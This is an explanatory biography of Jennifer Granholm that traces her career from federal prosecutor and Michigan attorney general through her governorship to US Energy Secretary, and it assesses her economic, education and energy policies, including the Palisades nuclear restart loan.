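# Jennifer Granholm: from governor of Michigan to US Secretary of Energy

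## Who is Jennifer Granholm, and how did she reach the governor's office?

Jennifer Mulhern Granholm (born February 5, 1959) is a Canadian-born American lawyer and Democratic politician. She was attorney general of Michigan from January 1999 to January 2003, governor of Michigan from January 2003 to January 2011, and US secretary of energy from February 2021 to January 2025. She was the first woman to hold either Michigan office. Between her time as governor and as energy secretary, she taught law and public policy at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 she joined DGA Group, an advisory and lobbying firm.

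In her testimony to the Senate before her confirmation, *Statement of Jennifer M. Granholm* (2021), Granholm named three missions of the Department of Energy (DOE). The first is national security, which includes cleaning up Cold War sites and maintaining US nuclear weapons, a job done by DOE's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The second is the scientific work of DOE's 17 national laboratories, and the third is turning that research into industries and jobs. An energy secretary also has two reasons to deal with AI. The laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and large AI models need computing on a similar scale. Commercial AI also runs in data centers, which use large amounts of electricity.

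### From Vancouver to Harvard

Granholm's parents, both bank tellers, moved the family from Vancouver to California when she was four. Neither had studied beyond high school. Her father grew up in rural poverty, and she told the senators that her grandfather had killed himself during the Great Depression because he could not find work. She said her belief that the country "cannot leave our people behind" came from this history. Jobs have been her main political subject since she became governor.

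Granholm tried acting before law. After high school she went to Hollywood, where she supported herself partly as a tour guide at Universal Studios. An admiring Harvard Law School profile from the summer of 2002 quoted her on why she changed her mind: she disliked how Los Angeles treated women, and concluded that nobody would take her seriously unless she went to the best college she could. In 1980 she became a US citizen and worked on John Anderson's independent presidential campaign. She then enrolled at Berkeley, the first in her family to go to college. According to Iowa State University's Catt Center, which studies women and politics, she earned her degree in political science and French in 1984.

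She graduated in 1987 from Harvard Law School, where she was editor-in-chief of the *Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review* and joined protests to make the university sell its investments in South Africa. She also met Daniel Mulhern, a fellow student from Michigan, at Harvard. They married in 1986 and settled in his home state. Her first legal job, in 1987 and 1988, was as a law clerk to Judge Damon Keith of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states. Keith was a well-known champion of civil rights, and Granholm still mentioned the clerkship when she campaigned for governor 14 years later.

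### Prosecutor and county lawyer

After working in the executive office of Wayne County, which includes Detroit, Granholm became an assistant US attorney and prosecuted drug dealers, gang members, child pornographers and credit card fraudsters. The president appoints a US attorney for each federal court district, and the assistants do most of the casework. They direct investigations with agencies such as the FBI, seek indictments from grand juries, negotiate guilty pleas and argue the trials. Some represent the government in civil suits instead. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan, based in Detroit, covers the eastern half of the state's Lower Peninsula, with 6.5 million people, and employs about 120 assistants, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

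Granholm is usually said to have won convictions against 151 of 154 defendants, or 98%. Michigan Women Forward's *Jennifer Mulhern Granholm*, a tribute from the group behind the state's women's hall of fame, gives the same rate. Neither version lists the cases, so the number is best read as a campaign-era claim that nobody has seriously disputed. It is also less remarkable than it sounds, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *Year in Review* for the neighboring federal district reports a conviction rate above 95% for the whole office. Granholm's count very probably includes people who pleaded guilty, because 154 defendants in about four years is one every nine or ten days, too many for full jury trials.

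She next became corporation counsel of Wayne County, the head of its law department, and was the youngest person to have held the post. She defended the county against lawsuits, sued the state over road taxes and worked to uphold environmental laws.

The dates of both appointments are uncertain by a year. The State Bar of Michigan (2003), the National Governors Association's *Jennifer M. Granholm* and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Jennifer M. Granholm* all give 1990 for the prosecutor's job and 1994 for the county one, while other accounts give 1991 and 1995. More sources support the earlier dates, but the three biographies share so much wording that they probably derive from a single official text. The Energy Department's version is also imprecise about other years, listing her as attorney general "from 1998 to 2002". Without an appointment record, 1990 and 1994 are only the likelier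 dates.

### The 1998 race for attorney general

In 1998 Frank Kelley, Michigan's attorney general since Granholm was two years old, decided to retire. Granholm had never run for office and had three young children. By her account, Mulhern talked her into running, and he became the children's main caregiver. No other Democrat sought the nomination. Her Republican opponent was John Smietanka, a former US attorney for the western half of the state who had run for the job in 1994.

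Granholm and Smietanka began politely and agreed on a good deal, including more work against internet crime. In mid-September Smietanka started running television ads calling her "inexperienced" and a "dangerous" liberal. He also tried to tie her to a plan by Geoffrey Fieger, the Democratic candidate for governor, for shorter sentences for non-violent criminals, although she had disavowed it the day Fieger released it. Kelley answered with an ad calling Smietanka's campaign dishonest, which Granholm credited with giving her campaign "a great boost". Smietanka objected to Democratic ads about his late child support payments and said they contained lies about how much of his own money he had put into the race, the Associated Press reported in The Michigan Daily's *Granholm* (1998). Republicans accused Granholm of inflating her résumé.

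She won by 52.1% to 47.9%, a margin of 124,706 votes. According to Polidata's *Election History for Michigan*, she led by 203,758 votes in the Detroit television market, so she lost the rest of the state by about 79,000. Her statewide win, on a day when Republicans took the governorship and the legislature, made her an obvious candidate for higher office. Republicans later argued over who was to blame for the loss. John Engler, the Republican governor, had wanted G. Scott Romney as the nominee and maintained that Romney would have beaten her. Smietanka blamed Engler for trying to push him aside and then giving him too little support.

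### Attorney general, 1999–2003

A state attorney general is the state government's lawyer, a job Granholm described to the State Bar as running the largest law firm in Michigan. The attorney general also has wide discretion over which companies to investigate and sue, which Kelley had used for decades to build a reputation as a consumer advocate. Granholm continued that approach and set up the state's first High Tech Crime Unit to prosecute internet crimes.

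Shop prices became her most persistent subject. Michigan law then required retailers to put a price tag on each item, and her office sent inspectors into stores to compare the marked prices with those at the checkout. In the survey of late 1999 they visited 19 stores and concentrated on sale goods, where most mistakes turned up. Reuters' *Counting Too Many Penney's?* (1999) reports that scanners were wrong on 16.8% of purchases overall, and that 85% of the errors went against the customer. J.C. Penney did worst of the big chains, with 18 errors in 54 items, against 11 in 59 at Hudson's and 11 in 63 at Sears. Granholm sued Penney for deceptive sales practices. The company blamed human error, chiefly staff who left promotional signs up too long. In July 2000 it settled, paying a fine and agreeing to appoint "pricing associates" to watch for mistakes.

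The survey suggests that errors were common across the trade and mostly favored the stores. It does not show that a third of Penney's goods cost more at the register than on the shelf, though people often retell the case that way. The 18 items included errors of any kind, the inspectors checked only sale goods, and the samples were so small that some of the gap between Penney and its rivals could be chance.

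There were many more cases of this type:

- In October 1999 she sued Publishers Clearing House, a magazine seller, for making people think they had won its sweepstakes or would win if they bought something (The Michigan Daily's *Granholm sues Publishers Clearing House* (1999)).
- After the attacks of September 11, 2001, she sued three gas stations over sudden price rises, to as much as $3.29 a gallon at two of them. The complaint was that they had neither shown that they had repaid every overcharged customer nor paid a fine in compensation (Convenience Store News' *Detroit Retailers Sued for Price Gouging*).
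- In March 2002 she gave Home Depot ten days to respond to a threatened suit, after a survey of 14 stores in which between 15% and 55% of items had no price tag (Builder's *Michigan Moves Toward Suing Home Depot* (2002)).

Retailers thought Granholm was treating an honest industry as dishonest. Progressive Grocer's *Whitewash, not White Paper* reports that Larry Meyer, head of the Michigan Retailers Association, called her white paper on a proposed reform of the price-tag law "a whitewash". Meyer had an obvious interest, since his members wanted the law changed. But suits like these are inexpensive to bring, easy to explain on television and widely popular, and Granholm was a candidate for governor by the time of the Home Depot notice.

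The most direct accusation that Granholm was acting politically came from a golf course developer. In September 1998 a storm caused landslides at Arcadia Bluffs, a new course above Lake Michigan, and washed dirt and sand into the lake. In April 1999 Granholm announced a suit against the developer, RVP Development, alleging that poor construction had caused the erosion. RVP's president, Richard Postma, refused to pay $425,000 in state fines, said he had acted to stop the damage, and accused her of making him "a poster child for her campaign of the future". She replied that his grasp of Michigan politics was as poor as his golf course construction.

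The timing fits his claim, since Granholm ran for governor two years later and the suit brought her national press, but the state had a real case. *A Look Back to the Arcadia Bluffs Golf Course Landslides* (2010) reprints Andrew Overbeck's 2001 Golf Course News article on the litigation. RVP had sued its own builder for more than $4 million, claiming that the builder had blocked the drains during construction. The jury rejected the claim and ordered RVP to pay the builder over $500,000. The builder's lawyer had argued that the drainage design itself was deficient, and state environmental officials had already made RVP improve it. The verdict didn't resolve the state's complaint, but it made it harder for RVP to blame the builder. The state's case also had weaknesses, and its lawyers changed their legal theory from a breach of the erosion permit to a violation of a law against dumping toxic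 substances in the lake. RVP settled in August 2003, when Granholm was already governor, for $125,000, less than a third of the original fines. The suit probably had merit and probably also helped her career, but we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more to her.

### The 2002 campaigns

Term limits barred Engler from running again in 2002, and three prominent Democrats wanted to succeed him. James Blanchard had been governor from 1983 to 1991 and then ambassador to Canada. David Bonior had served 13 terms in Congress and had been the second-ranking Democrat in the House. Granholm had held elected office for only three years, but she raised more money than either man and led the polls throughout.

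Her rivals attacked her inexperience and her Canadian roots. Blanchard ran an ad in which a coach picks him for the team because "it's no time for rookies", which Granholm took as telling the girl to stay out of the boys' locker room. Bonior ran one against Canadian trash in Michigan landfills, which she took as a remark about herself. Opponents also made a more substantial charge of cronyism. Shortly after she left her county post in 1998, Mulhern's leadership training company received county contracts worth nearly $300,000, including one for which it was the highest bidder. Granholm and her supporters answered that nobody had broken any ethics rule and that he had earned the work on merit.

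Opponents also complained that she avoided specifics, although she had published hundreds of proposals on health, schools and the environment. A stronger criticism was that she didn't say what her plans would cost. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, reviewed her education plan that year. The plan included more pre-school, state "Turnaround Teams" for failing schools, help with student loans for teachers in hard-to-staff posts, and a school-leaving age of 18 instead of 16. The center noted that she had put no price on any of this, as the *Lansing State Journal* had already pointed out in an editorial, and that seven of her 11 policies were already in bills before the legislature. The center was hardly a neutral judge, since it favors school vouchers, which she opposed. But the missing costs mattered because the next governor stood to inherit a deficit of nearly $1 billion.

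On August 6 she won the primary with 47.7% of the vote to Bonior's 28.0% and Blanchard's 24.3%. "The bottom line is that the women's vote did it," the pollster Ed Sarpolus told The State News in *Granholm edges Blanchard, Bonior* (2002). He also pointed to her strength in western Michigan. She may have benefited from having two opponents, both veterans of the same generation, split the remaining vote, though many of Blanchard's supporters might well have preferred her to Bonior.

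The Republican nominee was Dick Posthumus, Engler's lieutenant governor, who promised to continue Engler's work. Granholm ran as a crime fighter and consumer advocate, and attacked the administration for starting with a budget surplus and ending with a deficit. Posthumus warned that she would raise taxes. He also released a memo in which Kwame Kilpatrick, the mayor of Detroit, asked for more appointments for Black people and more work for Detroit contractors under a Granholm administration. Posthumus presented the memo as evidence of Democratic corruption. Granholm denied receiving it, said she would not have agreed to it, and accused Posthumus of trying to divide voters by race.

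In November 2002, Granholm beat Posthumus by 51.4% to 47.4%, in a year when Republicans gained seats in both houses of Congress. The geographic pattern of the vote was much the same as in 1998. She won Wayne County by about 208,000 votes and lost the rest of Michigan by about 80,000, and Posthumus carried 10 of the state's 15 congressional districts. On January 1, 2003, she became Michigan's first Democratic governor in 12 years.

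## What did she do as governor, and what did she take from it to Berkeley?

When Granholm took office in January 2003, Michigan had been losing jobs since payrolls peaked in June 2000. Over that period, the number of unemployed people rose from about 192,000 to 329,000, according to FRED's official data series *Unemployed Persons in Michigan*. The state's unemployment rate averaged 7.3% in 2003, up from 6.2% in 2002. That was the fourth-highest rate of any state, compared with 6.0% nationally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State and Regional Unemployment, 2003 Annual Averages* (2004).

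The main cause was the decline of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, which were losing customers to foreign companies that had built most of their American plants in the South. The Chicago Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, counted 17 domestic assembly plants in Michigan and one foreign-brand plant, a Mazda factory partly owned by Ford. Michigan lost 42% of its auto assembly jobs between 2000 and July 2005, while the US outside Michigan, Ohio and Indiana lost 14%.

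Fewer jobs meant less tax revenue, and Michigan's constitution requires a balanced budget. Granholm faced a deficit of about $1.7 billion in her first year and made many spending cuts to close it, though she objected to proposals to cut homeless shelters and mental health agencies. Republicans controlled both houses of the legislature throughout her first term. Their leaders called her a "do-nothing governor" in 2004. In February 2005 they refused to vote on her budget, citing its cuts to higher education, although the legislature had voted for such cuts in earlier years.

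### The Jobs Fund and the school curriculum

Granholm's largest attempt to make Michigan less dependent on the auto industry was the 21st Century Jobs Fund, which began in 2006. Tobacco companies pay Michigan every year under a 1990s legal settlement. Under a state law, *MCL 12.257*, Michigan sold investors part of its future payments and put the proceeds into the fund. The legislature also assigned the fund $75 million a year of other tobacco money from 2008 through 2026. Officials used the money for grants, loans and investments in life sciences, alternative energy, advanced manufacturing and homeland security.

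Granholm promised that people would be "blown away" by the results, but they were poor. By the time of a 2011 report to the legislature, the fund had spent more than $400 million and created about 2,300 jobs, or about $175,000 per job, according to *State bets big for jobs; gains are expensive* from Bridge Michigan, a nonprofit news outlet. The Mackinac Center put the job total at less than a tenth of what she had predicted. People usually describe the program as a $2 billion fund, but Bridge Michigan describes it as $1 billion over ten years. Either way, most of the money was unspent when she left office.

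The job count is a little unfair to her, since young technology companies take years to hire and these started in a deep recession. But it may also include jobs that would have existed without the fund, and the state's reporting was unreliable. One part of the program, the Centers of Energy Excellence, had distributed about $64 million. Officials told the legislature that companies with its grants had created 75% of the jobs they promised, but the state's auditor general found that they had met only 19% of their original projections, the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Audit*. Officials had relied on the companies' own numbers without checking them.

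Her education policy had a similar aim. Many of the factory jobs Michigan was losing had paid well without requiring a degree. In 2004 she asked her lieutenant governor, John Cherry, to lead a commission on doubling the number of college graduates. One result was the Michigan Merit Curriculum, which required every high school student to take college-preparatory courses, starting with the class of 2011. Students needed four years each of math and English, and three each of science and social studies.

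Independent researchers have evaluated this policy better than any of her others. Jacob, Dynarski and colleagues (2016) found that it had little effect on how students did. Scores clearly improved only on the science section of the ACT, a college entrance exam, where students who entered high school least prepared improved more than their peers. Graduation rates may have fallen slightly among the least prepared students, but the researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

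A later study by Soobin Kim and others, described in MSUToday's *More Michigan students taking, passing advanced math*, was more favorable. Students at low-income schools completed, on average, a full semester more of math, and the curriculum also seemed to lead more students to enroll in college. The two studies are compatible. The law changed which courses poorer students took, but there is much less evidence of the extra learning that Granholm's economic argument depended on.

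### Re-election and the budget fight of 2007

Granholm's Republican opponent in 2006 was Dick DeVos, the former head of the direct-selling company Amway. The weak economy should have helped him. Granholm and the state Democratic Party ran ads about her efforts to revive it and accused DeVos of cutting Michigan jobs at Amway. She won by 56% to 42%, a far larger margin than in 2002. Democrats also won the state House, but Republicans kept the Senate.

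The divided legislature could not agree on how to close the next deficit. When the budget year ended on September 30, 2007 without a deal, nonessential state services shut down for about four hours early on October 1. The deal that ended the shutdown combined spending cuts with higher taxes. The income tax rate rose from 3.9% to 4.35%, and a new tax applied to an odd mix of services, including ski lifts, interior design and landscaping. Businesses hated the service tax so much that lawmakers repealed it before it raised any money and put a surcharge on the main business tax instead.

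Opponents started recall campaigns against Granholm and the legislators who had voted for the increases. Standard & Poor's cut the state's credit rating from AA to AA−, which tends to make borrowing more expensive. Granholm's approval rating fell from 43% in August to 32% in December, one of the lowest of any governor.

### No Worker Left Behind

In August 2007 Granholm launched No Worker Left Behind, which paid for unemployed and displaced workers to retrain, usually at community colleges. It offered up to $5,000 a year for two years, and the training had to be for a high-demand occupation or an emerging industry.

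In the first 18 months of No Worker Left Behind, 62,206 people enrolled and 34,355 finished. Of those who finished, 72% found or kept a job, according to the State of Michigan's *Granholm Says No Worker Left Behind to Continue* (2009). Most of them kept the job they already had. ATD's *Michigan workers who finished retraining get, keep jobs* (2009), citing a newspaper account of the state's review, reports that about 16,840 people kept their jobs and only about 7,860 found new work, fewer than a quarter of those who finished. Bridge Michigan gives a success rate of 48% for people who were unemployed or underemployed when they started.

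The numbers had improved by July 2010, when almost 132,000 people had enrolled in No Worker Left Behind and about 58,000 had finished. Granholm said in the State of Michigan's *No Worker Left Behind Program Producing Results, Granholm Says* (2010) that 59% of the previously unemployed or underemployed people who finished had found new jobs.

All of these are the state's own counts, and none has a comparison group. The Mackinac Center pointed out that similar workers who never joined might have done just as well by spending more time looking for work or finding training on their own. That objection is correct, regardless of the center's politics. Bridge Michigan's *Survey says old Michigan jobs training program worked* reports a later survey of 4,231 participants. Nearly two-thirds of those who had completed training had found employment, and many valued the program, but the survey covered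 only people who took part, so the same objection applies. The program cost about $500 million, or roughly $3,800 for each person enrolled. It clearly gave many people an education they wanted, but we don't know how many jobs it added.

### Renewable electricity and films

In her State of the State address in January 2008, Granholm proposed that Michigan get 10% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2015 and 25% by 2025. The legislature enacted only the first target. Voters rejected a 25% requirement in 2012, after she had left office, though accounts of her record sometimes credit her with both targets.

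The law puts the obligation on utilities, which can build wind or solar plants themselves, buy power from other companies, or buy credits that certify renewable generation elsewhere. This gives developers a guaranteed market, which Granholm hoped would also attract factories making the equipment. The utilities broadly met the 2015 target, mostly with wind, and in 2016 the legislature raised the requirement to 15% by 2021. The law is probably her most durable energy policy, though it was more successful at producing electricity than at creating the manufacturing jobs she had emphasized.

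The film incentives she signed in April 2008 were less durable. They returned up to 42% of what a production spent in Michigan, among the most generous terms in the country. The tax credit was refundable, so the state paid companies any amount above what they owed in tax. Visiting producers owed Michigan little tax, so the credit was mostly a cash subsidy. It brought in productions quickly, but they had no reason to stay without it. Granholm's successor, the Republican Rick Snyder, capped the incentives in 2011, and the state ended them in 2015.

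### The removal hearing of Kwame Kilpatrick

Michigan law allows the governor to remove local elected officials for misconduct. In May 2008 the Detroit City Council asked Granholm to remove Mayor Kilpatrick, who faced eight felony charges at the time and ten later. The request was awkward because Republicans had tried to tie her to Kilpatrick in 2002 and Democrats needed Detroit to win statewide elections.

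She held an inquiry and then presided over a public hearing on September 3, in effect as the judge. She set out the legal basis, heard arguments and took evidence from three witnesses. The next morning Kilpatrick agreed to plea deals in two criminal cases, and both deals required him to resign. Granholm adjourned the hearing and said she would cancel it once his resignation took effect. She never had to rule, though the prospect of removal probably added to the pressure on him to accept the deals.

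### The rescue of the car makers

In late 2008, during the financial crisis, GM and Chrysler were running out of cash and no private lender would finance them. Granholm campaigned for federal loans. After a rescue bill failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush lent the companies $17.4 billion from the fund Congress had created for banks. President Barack Obama's task force then judged their recovery plans inadequate and put both companies through bankruptcy, Chrysler in April 2009 and GM in June. Federal money kept them operating while they shed debts, factories and dealers. The federal government put about $80 billion into the industry overall and eventually recovered all but about $9 billion.

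Granholm advocated for the rescue but did not design it. She joined Obama's economic advisory team after his election, which gave her access, but the White House and the Treasury made the decisions.

The rescue came too late to prevent a terrible year in Michigan. Unemployment reached 15.3% in September 2009, the highest of any state, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *State unemployment rates in September 2009* (2009). After later revisions, the State of Michigan now puts the peak at 14.6%, in June 2009. Granholm said inflation-adjusted state revenue had fallen to a 45-year low, according to the State of Michigan's *Granholm Calls 2009 Watershed Year in Effort to Diversify Economy* (2009). In her last State of the State address, she called the period "a decade of hell", according to The Bond Buyer's *Michigan's Granholm Says Goodbye to 'Decade of Hell'*.

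She was more hopeful about batteries for electric cars. Michigan offered companies that built battery factories in the state large refundable tax credits, which they could combine with federal grants. In August 2009 the Department of Energy awarded $2.4 billion for batteries and electric vehicles, and more than $1 billion of it went to projects in Michigan.

Demand for electric cars then grew much more slowly than the companies had planned. A123 Systems, one of the main recipients of public money, went bankrupt in 2012. LG Chem finished a factory in Holland, Michigan, but had so few orders that federal investigators found workers playing cards and watching films at public expense. The factory started production in 2013 and has since expanded a great deal. The battery policy looked like a failure when Granholm's critics first assessed it. It looks considerably better now, although some of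 the public money went to companies that did not survive.

### How much was her fault?

Michigan had 706,000 fewer jobs in 2010 than in 2001, a fall of 15.8%, according to the think tank Michigan Future, which blames the domestic car industry for most of the decline before the 2008 recession. Granholm agreed, saying in Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Manufacturing a Legacy* that no governor could control globalization or the bankruptcies of GM and Chrysler. James Hohman of the Mackinac Center, which publishes Michigan Capitol Confidential, replied that her record outside the auto industry was no better.

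The critics' strongest figure comes from another article in the same outlet, Michigan Capitol Confidential's *During the 'Lost Decade,' Michigan Shed More Jobs Than U.S*. Michigan lost 219,000 jobs making cars and other transportation equipment during the decade, only 27% of its total losses. But this counts only the factory jobs. When an assembly plant closes, its suppliers lose orders and its former workers spend less in local shops and restaurants. If each lost factory job led to the loss of just two others in the state, vehicle manufacturing would explain about four-fifths of the decline, and some estimates for Michigan are well above two. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency, the chamber's nonpartisan budget office, attributed more than 76% of the jobs Michigan lost between mid-2003 and 2007 to manufacturing.

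Taxes are a weak explanation, mainly because the big increases came in October 2007. By then Michigan had been losing jobs for seven years, including more than two under Engler, who cut taxes. The Mackinac Center itself reports that Michigan lost 5.5% of its jobs between November 2001 and December 2007, while the country gained 5.3%. The tax increases may have made the following recession somewhat worse, but it was so severe that their effect would be hard to detect. A better complaint about the subsidies is that they wasted money, since they were too small to do much damage to an economy with about four million jobs.

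Critics also compare Michigan with Indiana. The Mackinac Center argues that Indiana relied even more on manufacturing yet avoided a decade-long recession. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who blames manufacturing in general, but Indiana had Toyota and Isuzu plants, while Michigan depended on three shrinking car makers. CEPR's *Manufacturing Jobs in the Midwest* reports that Indiana still lost 22% of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2008, compared with more than a third in Michigan. Perhaps better policies would have brought more foreign car makers to Michigan, but most of them had chosen their main US sites before 2003.

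A Bridge Michigan commentary defending her also makes a mistake. It rightly argues that governors have little control over the economy, but it says that manufacturing in Michigan was flat for her first five years. Senate Fiscal Agency figures show that the state lost 93,500 manufacturing jobs, or 12.9%, between mid-2003 and mid-2007, and that 48 states did better.

Michigan's job market was improving when she left office. Unemployment fell from 13.7% in January 2010 to 10.7% in January 2011, the largest fall of any state, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Regional and State Employment and Unemployment* (2011). But payrolls grew by 68,500 over the year while the number of unemployed people fell by about 167,000, so many people had probably stopped looking for work or left the state.

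Manufacturing did recover strongly. By 2016 Michigan had regained 98.2% of the manufacturing jobs it lost in the recession, against 29.7% nationally, according to the Chicago Fed. This was due in large part to the rescue of the car makers. Granholm told reporters that her biggest accomplishment was diversifying the economy and changing a culture oriented toward factory work, according to Michigan Public's *Granholm highlights changes in culture, economy* (2010). The auto industry's share of Michigan jobs did fall by almost half between 2000 and 2014, but mostly because so many auto jobs disappeared.

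### Berkeley, television and campaigns, 2011–2020

Term limits kept Granholm from running again in 2010. She returned to Berkeley to teach at its law school and its Goldman School of Public Policy, and in fall 2011 she gave a graduate course called "Governing in Tough Times". She also became a research fellow at the Berkeley Energy and Climate Institute and advised the Pew Charitable Trusts on clean energy.

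That September she and Daniel Mulhern published *A Governor's Story*, a book about what the rest of the country could learn from Michigan. She described her old job as the toughest facing any US governor, according to Michigan Public's *Jennifer Granholm looks back at her years as Michigan's Governor* (2011). The book's main argument is that tax cuts and smaller government cannot by themselves bring back industrial jobs. Granholm had cut spending and several business taxes in her first term, but factories kept closing. She concluded that government should work with companies to build new industries, as other countries do.

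Her favorite example was Greenville, a Michigan town of about 8,000 people where Electrolux employed about 2,700 at a refrigerator factory. When the company planned to move production to Mexico, the state, the town and the union offered it a package of tax breaks, wage concessions and help with a new factory. Electrolux turned it down, because nothing Michigan could offer would make up for Mexican wages of less than $2 an hour. Granholm told this story in a 2013 TED talk to argue that a state cannot compete alone with low-wage countries and that the US needed a national policy. However, a solar manufacturer that Michigan attracted to Greenville went bankrupt in 2012, so clean energy was not a safe replacement for the refrigerator factory.

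In the same talk she proposed a clean-energy competition among states. She took the idea from Race to the Top, an Obama program in which states competed for $4.35 billion in education grants and many changed their school laws to improve their chances. In her version, governors would compete for money by adopting clean-energy policies and building industries suited to their regions. The federal government would supply the money without having to impose one plan on every state. Granholm expected that Congress would not create such a competition, and it never did. She also suggested looking for private funding.

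She pursued the idea on a smaller scale through the American Jobs Project, which she founded at Berkeley. Its researchers wrote reports for individual states, identifying clean-energy industries each could build from its existing companies, skills and universities. She had tried something similar with batteries in Michigan, which already had engineers, suppliers and customers for car parts. The project avoided the scattered approach of the Jobs Fund, though recommending an industry did not provide the money to build it.

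Granholm stayed active in politics. In 2008 she had played Sarah Palin, the Republican vice-presidential candidate, in Joe Biden's practice debates. In 2012 she hosted *The War Room* on Current TV, a liberal cable channel, and her exuberant speech about the car rescue at the Democratic convention made her nationally known. She left Current TV in January 2013, when Al Jazeera bought it. She then helped lead Priorities USA Action, a fundraising group supporting Hillary Clinton, campaigned for Clinton in 2015 and 2016, and joined the team planning a Clinton presidency. In 2017 CNN hired her as a commentator. She also acquired a financial interest in electric transport, joining the boards of the charging company ChargePoint in 2016 and the bus maker Proterra in 2017.

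## What did she do as Secretary of Energy?

Biden had known Granholm since their debate practice in 2008. She lobbied to become energy secretary after that year's election, but Obama chose the physicist Steven Chu, according to *Biden Picks Former Gov. Jennifer Granholm for Energy Secretary* (Thomas, 2020). Granholm appeared with Biden in Detroit in August 2009 when he announced the federal battery grants.

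After Biden won the presidency in 2020, his advisers struggled over whether DOE needed an expert on the nuclear arsenal or someone with a vision for clean energy (Friedman, 2020, *Biden to Pick Jennifer Granholm, Former MI Gov., for Energy Secretary*). Granholm had no background in nuclear weapons, although weapons and Cold War cleanup take up most of DOE's budget. But she had argued for a decade that federal money should build clean-energy industries region by region, an approach close to Biden's plan for recovering from the pandemic.

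Some of the companies she had promoted in Michigan had failed, including United Solar Ovonic, the solar manufacturer in Greenville. Granholm had blamed DOE for making it wait 19 months for an answer on a loan guarantee, so she was about to run an office she had criticized for being slow. She also thought that failures were part of the job. "If you place no bets, you lose every time," she said in 2011 about Solyndra, a California solar company that collapsed after DOE had guaranteed more than $500 million of its debt. That is a fair defense of one bad loan, but it doesn't establish how many bad loans would be acceptable.

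The main tension at her Senate hearing on January 27, 2021, was over oil and gas. Biden had just frozen new drilling leases on federal land and rejected the Keystone XL oil pipeline from Canada. Granholm told the senators that fossil-fuel states could specialize in technologies that reduce carbon emissions. John Barrasso, the senior Republican on the energy committee, voted against her because he thought Biden wanted to "pull the plug on American energy dominance". The Senate confirmed her on February 25 by 64 votes to 35. Fourteen Republicans voted for her, including their leader, Mitch McConnell (Daly, 2021, *Former Michigan Gov. Granholm confirmed as energy secretary*). She took office the same day, becoming the second woman to hold the post.

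### Paying for construction

DOE had always financed some energy projects, but most of its money went to weapons, cleanup and research. The infrastructure law of November 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 also made it a major source of money for factories and power plants. Together with a fund for Puerto Rico's electricity system, they authorized $99 billion in additional DOE spending, according to E&E News' *DOE data system increasing risk of fraud, abuse*. DOE's annual budget had been about $40 billion. The department's inspector general gave Congress a higher total of over $128 billion (Donaldson, 2023). That total included the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that authorized research spending Congress still had to fund.

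Granholm had more control over grants than over tax credits. For a $1 billion factory, DOE could choose to give a company a $500 million grant, which the company would never have to repay. A 30% tax credit would instead cut the company's taxes by $300 million, but the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service run the credits, and any company that meets the conditions can claim most of them. Granholm had little say over these credits, which were the largest part of the Inflation Reduction Act. DOE did help run one manufacturing credit, known as 48C, as the department's Howell (2023) told Congress.

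With a loan guarantee, the company must repay the loan, but DOE promises to cover the debt if the company can't. This lets the company borrow at close to the government's interest rate. The lender is usually the Federal Financing Bank, part of the Treasury, which is why people often call these deals DOE loans. A guarantee costs taxpayers little if the factory succeeds, but could cost them most of the loan if it fails. Donaldson estimated in 2023 that the new laws had raised DOE's lending authority to $350 billion, though DOE never came close to lending that much.

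To award the grants, DOE created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in December 2021 with about $27 billion for large projects, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. By January 2025, the office had made awards to about 140 projects, GAO found. Companies generally had to pay at least half the cost, and some were paying up to 90%, Utility Dive reports. One program offered private companies $5.8 billion to reduce emissions from heavy industry.

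The infrastructure law also set aside $3.5 billion for four direct air capture hubs, groups of facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere and store it underground. In August 2023 Granholm announced up to $1.2 billion for the first two, in Louisiana and Texas. Each hub was eventually supposed to remove at least a million tons a year. Four of them would offset less than 0.1% of US carbon dioxide emissions, so the case for building them was that it might make the technology cheaper. Neither of the first two was operating when she left office.

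### The Palisades nuclear plant

The best-known loan of Granholm's term went to a project in her own state, the restart of Palisades, an 800-megawatt nuclear reactor on the shore of Lake Michigan. The reactor began commercial operation in 1971. Its owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022, and Holtec, a company that dismantles nuclear plants, took it over for decommissioning. Holtec soon decided to restart it instead, although the company had never operated a reactor and nobody in the United States had brought one back from decommissioning.

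The Inflation Reduction Act, passed three months after the closure, created a loan program for reviving or replacing energy plants that had stopped running. Palisades was the first project to receive a loan guarantee from the program, according to Power Magazine's *Trump Administration Backs $1.52B Loan for Palisades Nuclear Restart*.

Granholm announced a conditional commitment for the guarantee, worth up to $1.52 billion, on March 27, 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Holtec conditionally gets its $1.5 billion loan from DOE to restart Palisades* (2024). DOE closed the deal in September, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Palisades*. Utility Dive reports that the money was for inspecting, testing, restoring and replacing existing equipment. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Record of Decision* (2024) limited the first approval to restoration and maintenance. Holtec could not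 use the guarantee to refuel the reactor or generate power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent safety regulator, had finished its review.

To repay the loan, Holtec also needed customers. Two electricity cooperatives, Wolverine and Hoosier Energy, agreed to buy a combined 804 megawatts, essentially the plant's whole output. The Department of Agriculture awarded the cooperatives about $1.3 billion, mainly to offset the price of the power, and Michigan contributed $300 million to the restart. DOE estimated that the plant would support 650 permanent jobs, plus 2,000 temporary workers during the refueling and maintenance shutdowns every 18 months.

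Holtec planned to restart Palisades in October 2025 but missed that date by more than a year, partly because corrosion in the steam generators took months to repair. Crews began loading fuel at the end of August 2026. In September Holtec stopped the work because a fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods, had tilted after a machine set it down in the reactor. Combs (2026), in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*, reports that the regulator allowed Holtec to retrieve the assembly in October and that the restart continued despite findings about the plant's safety work environment. Holtec had a machine designed and built in two weeks to recover the assembly.

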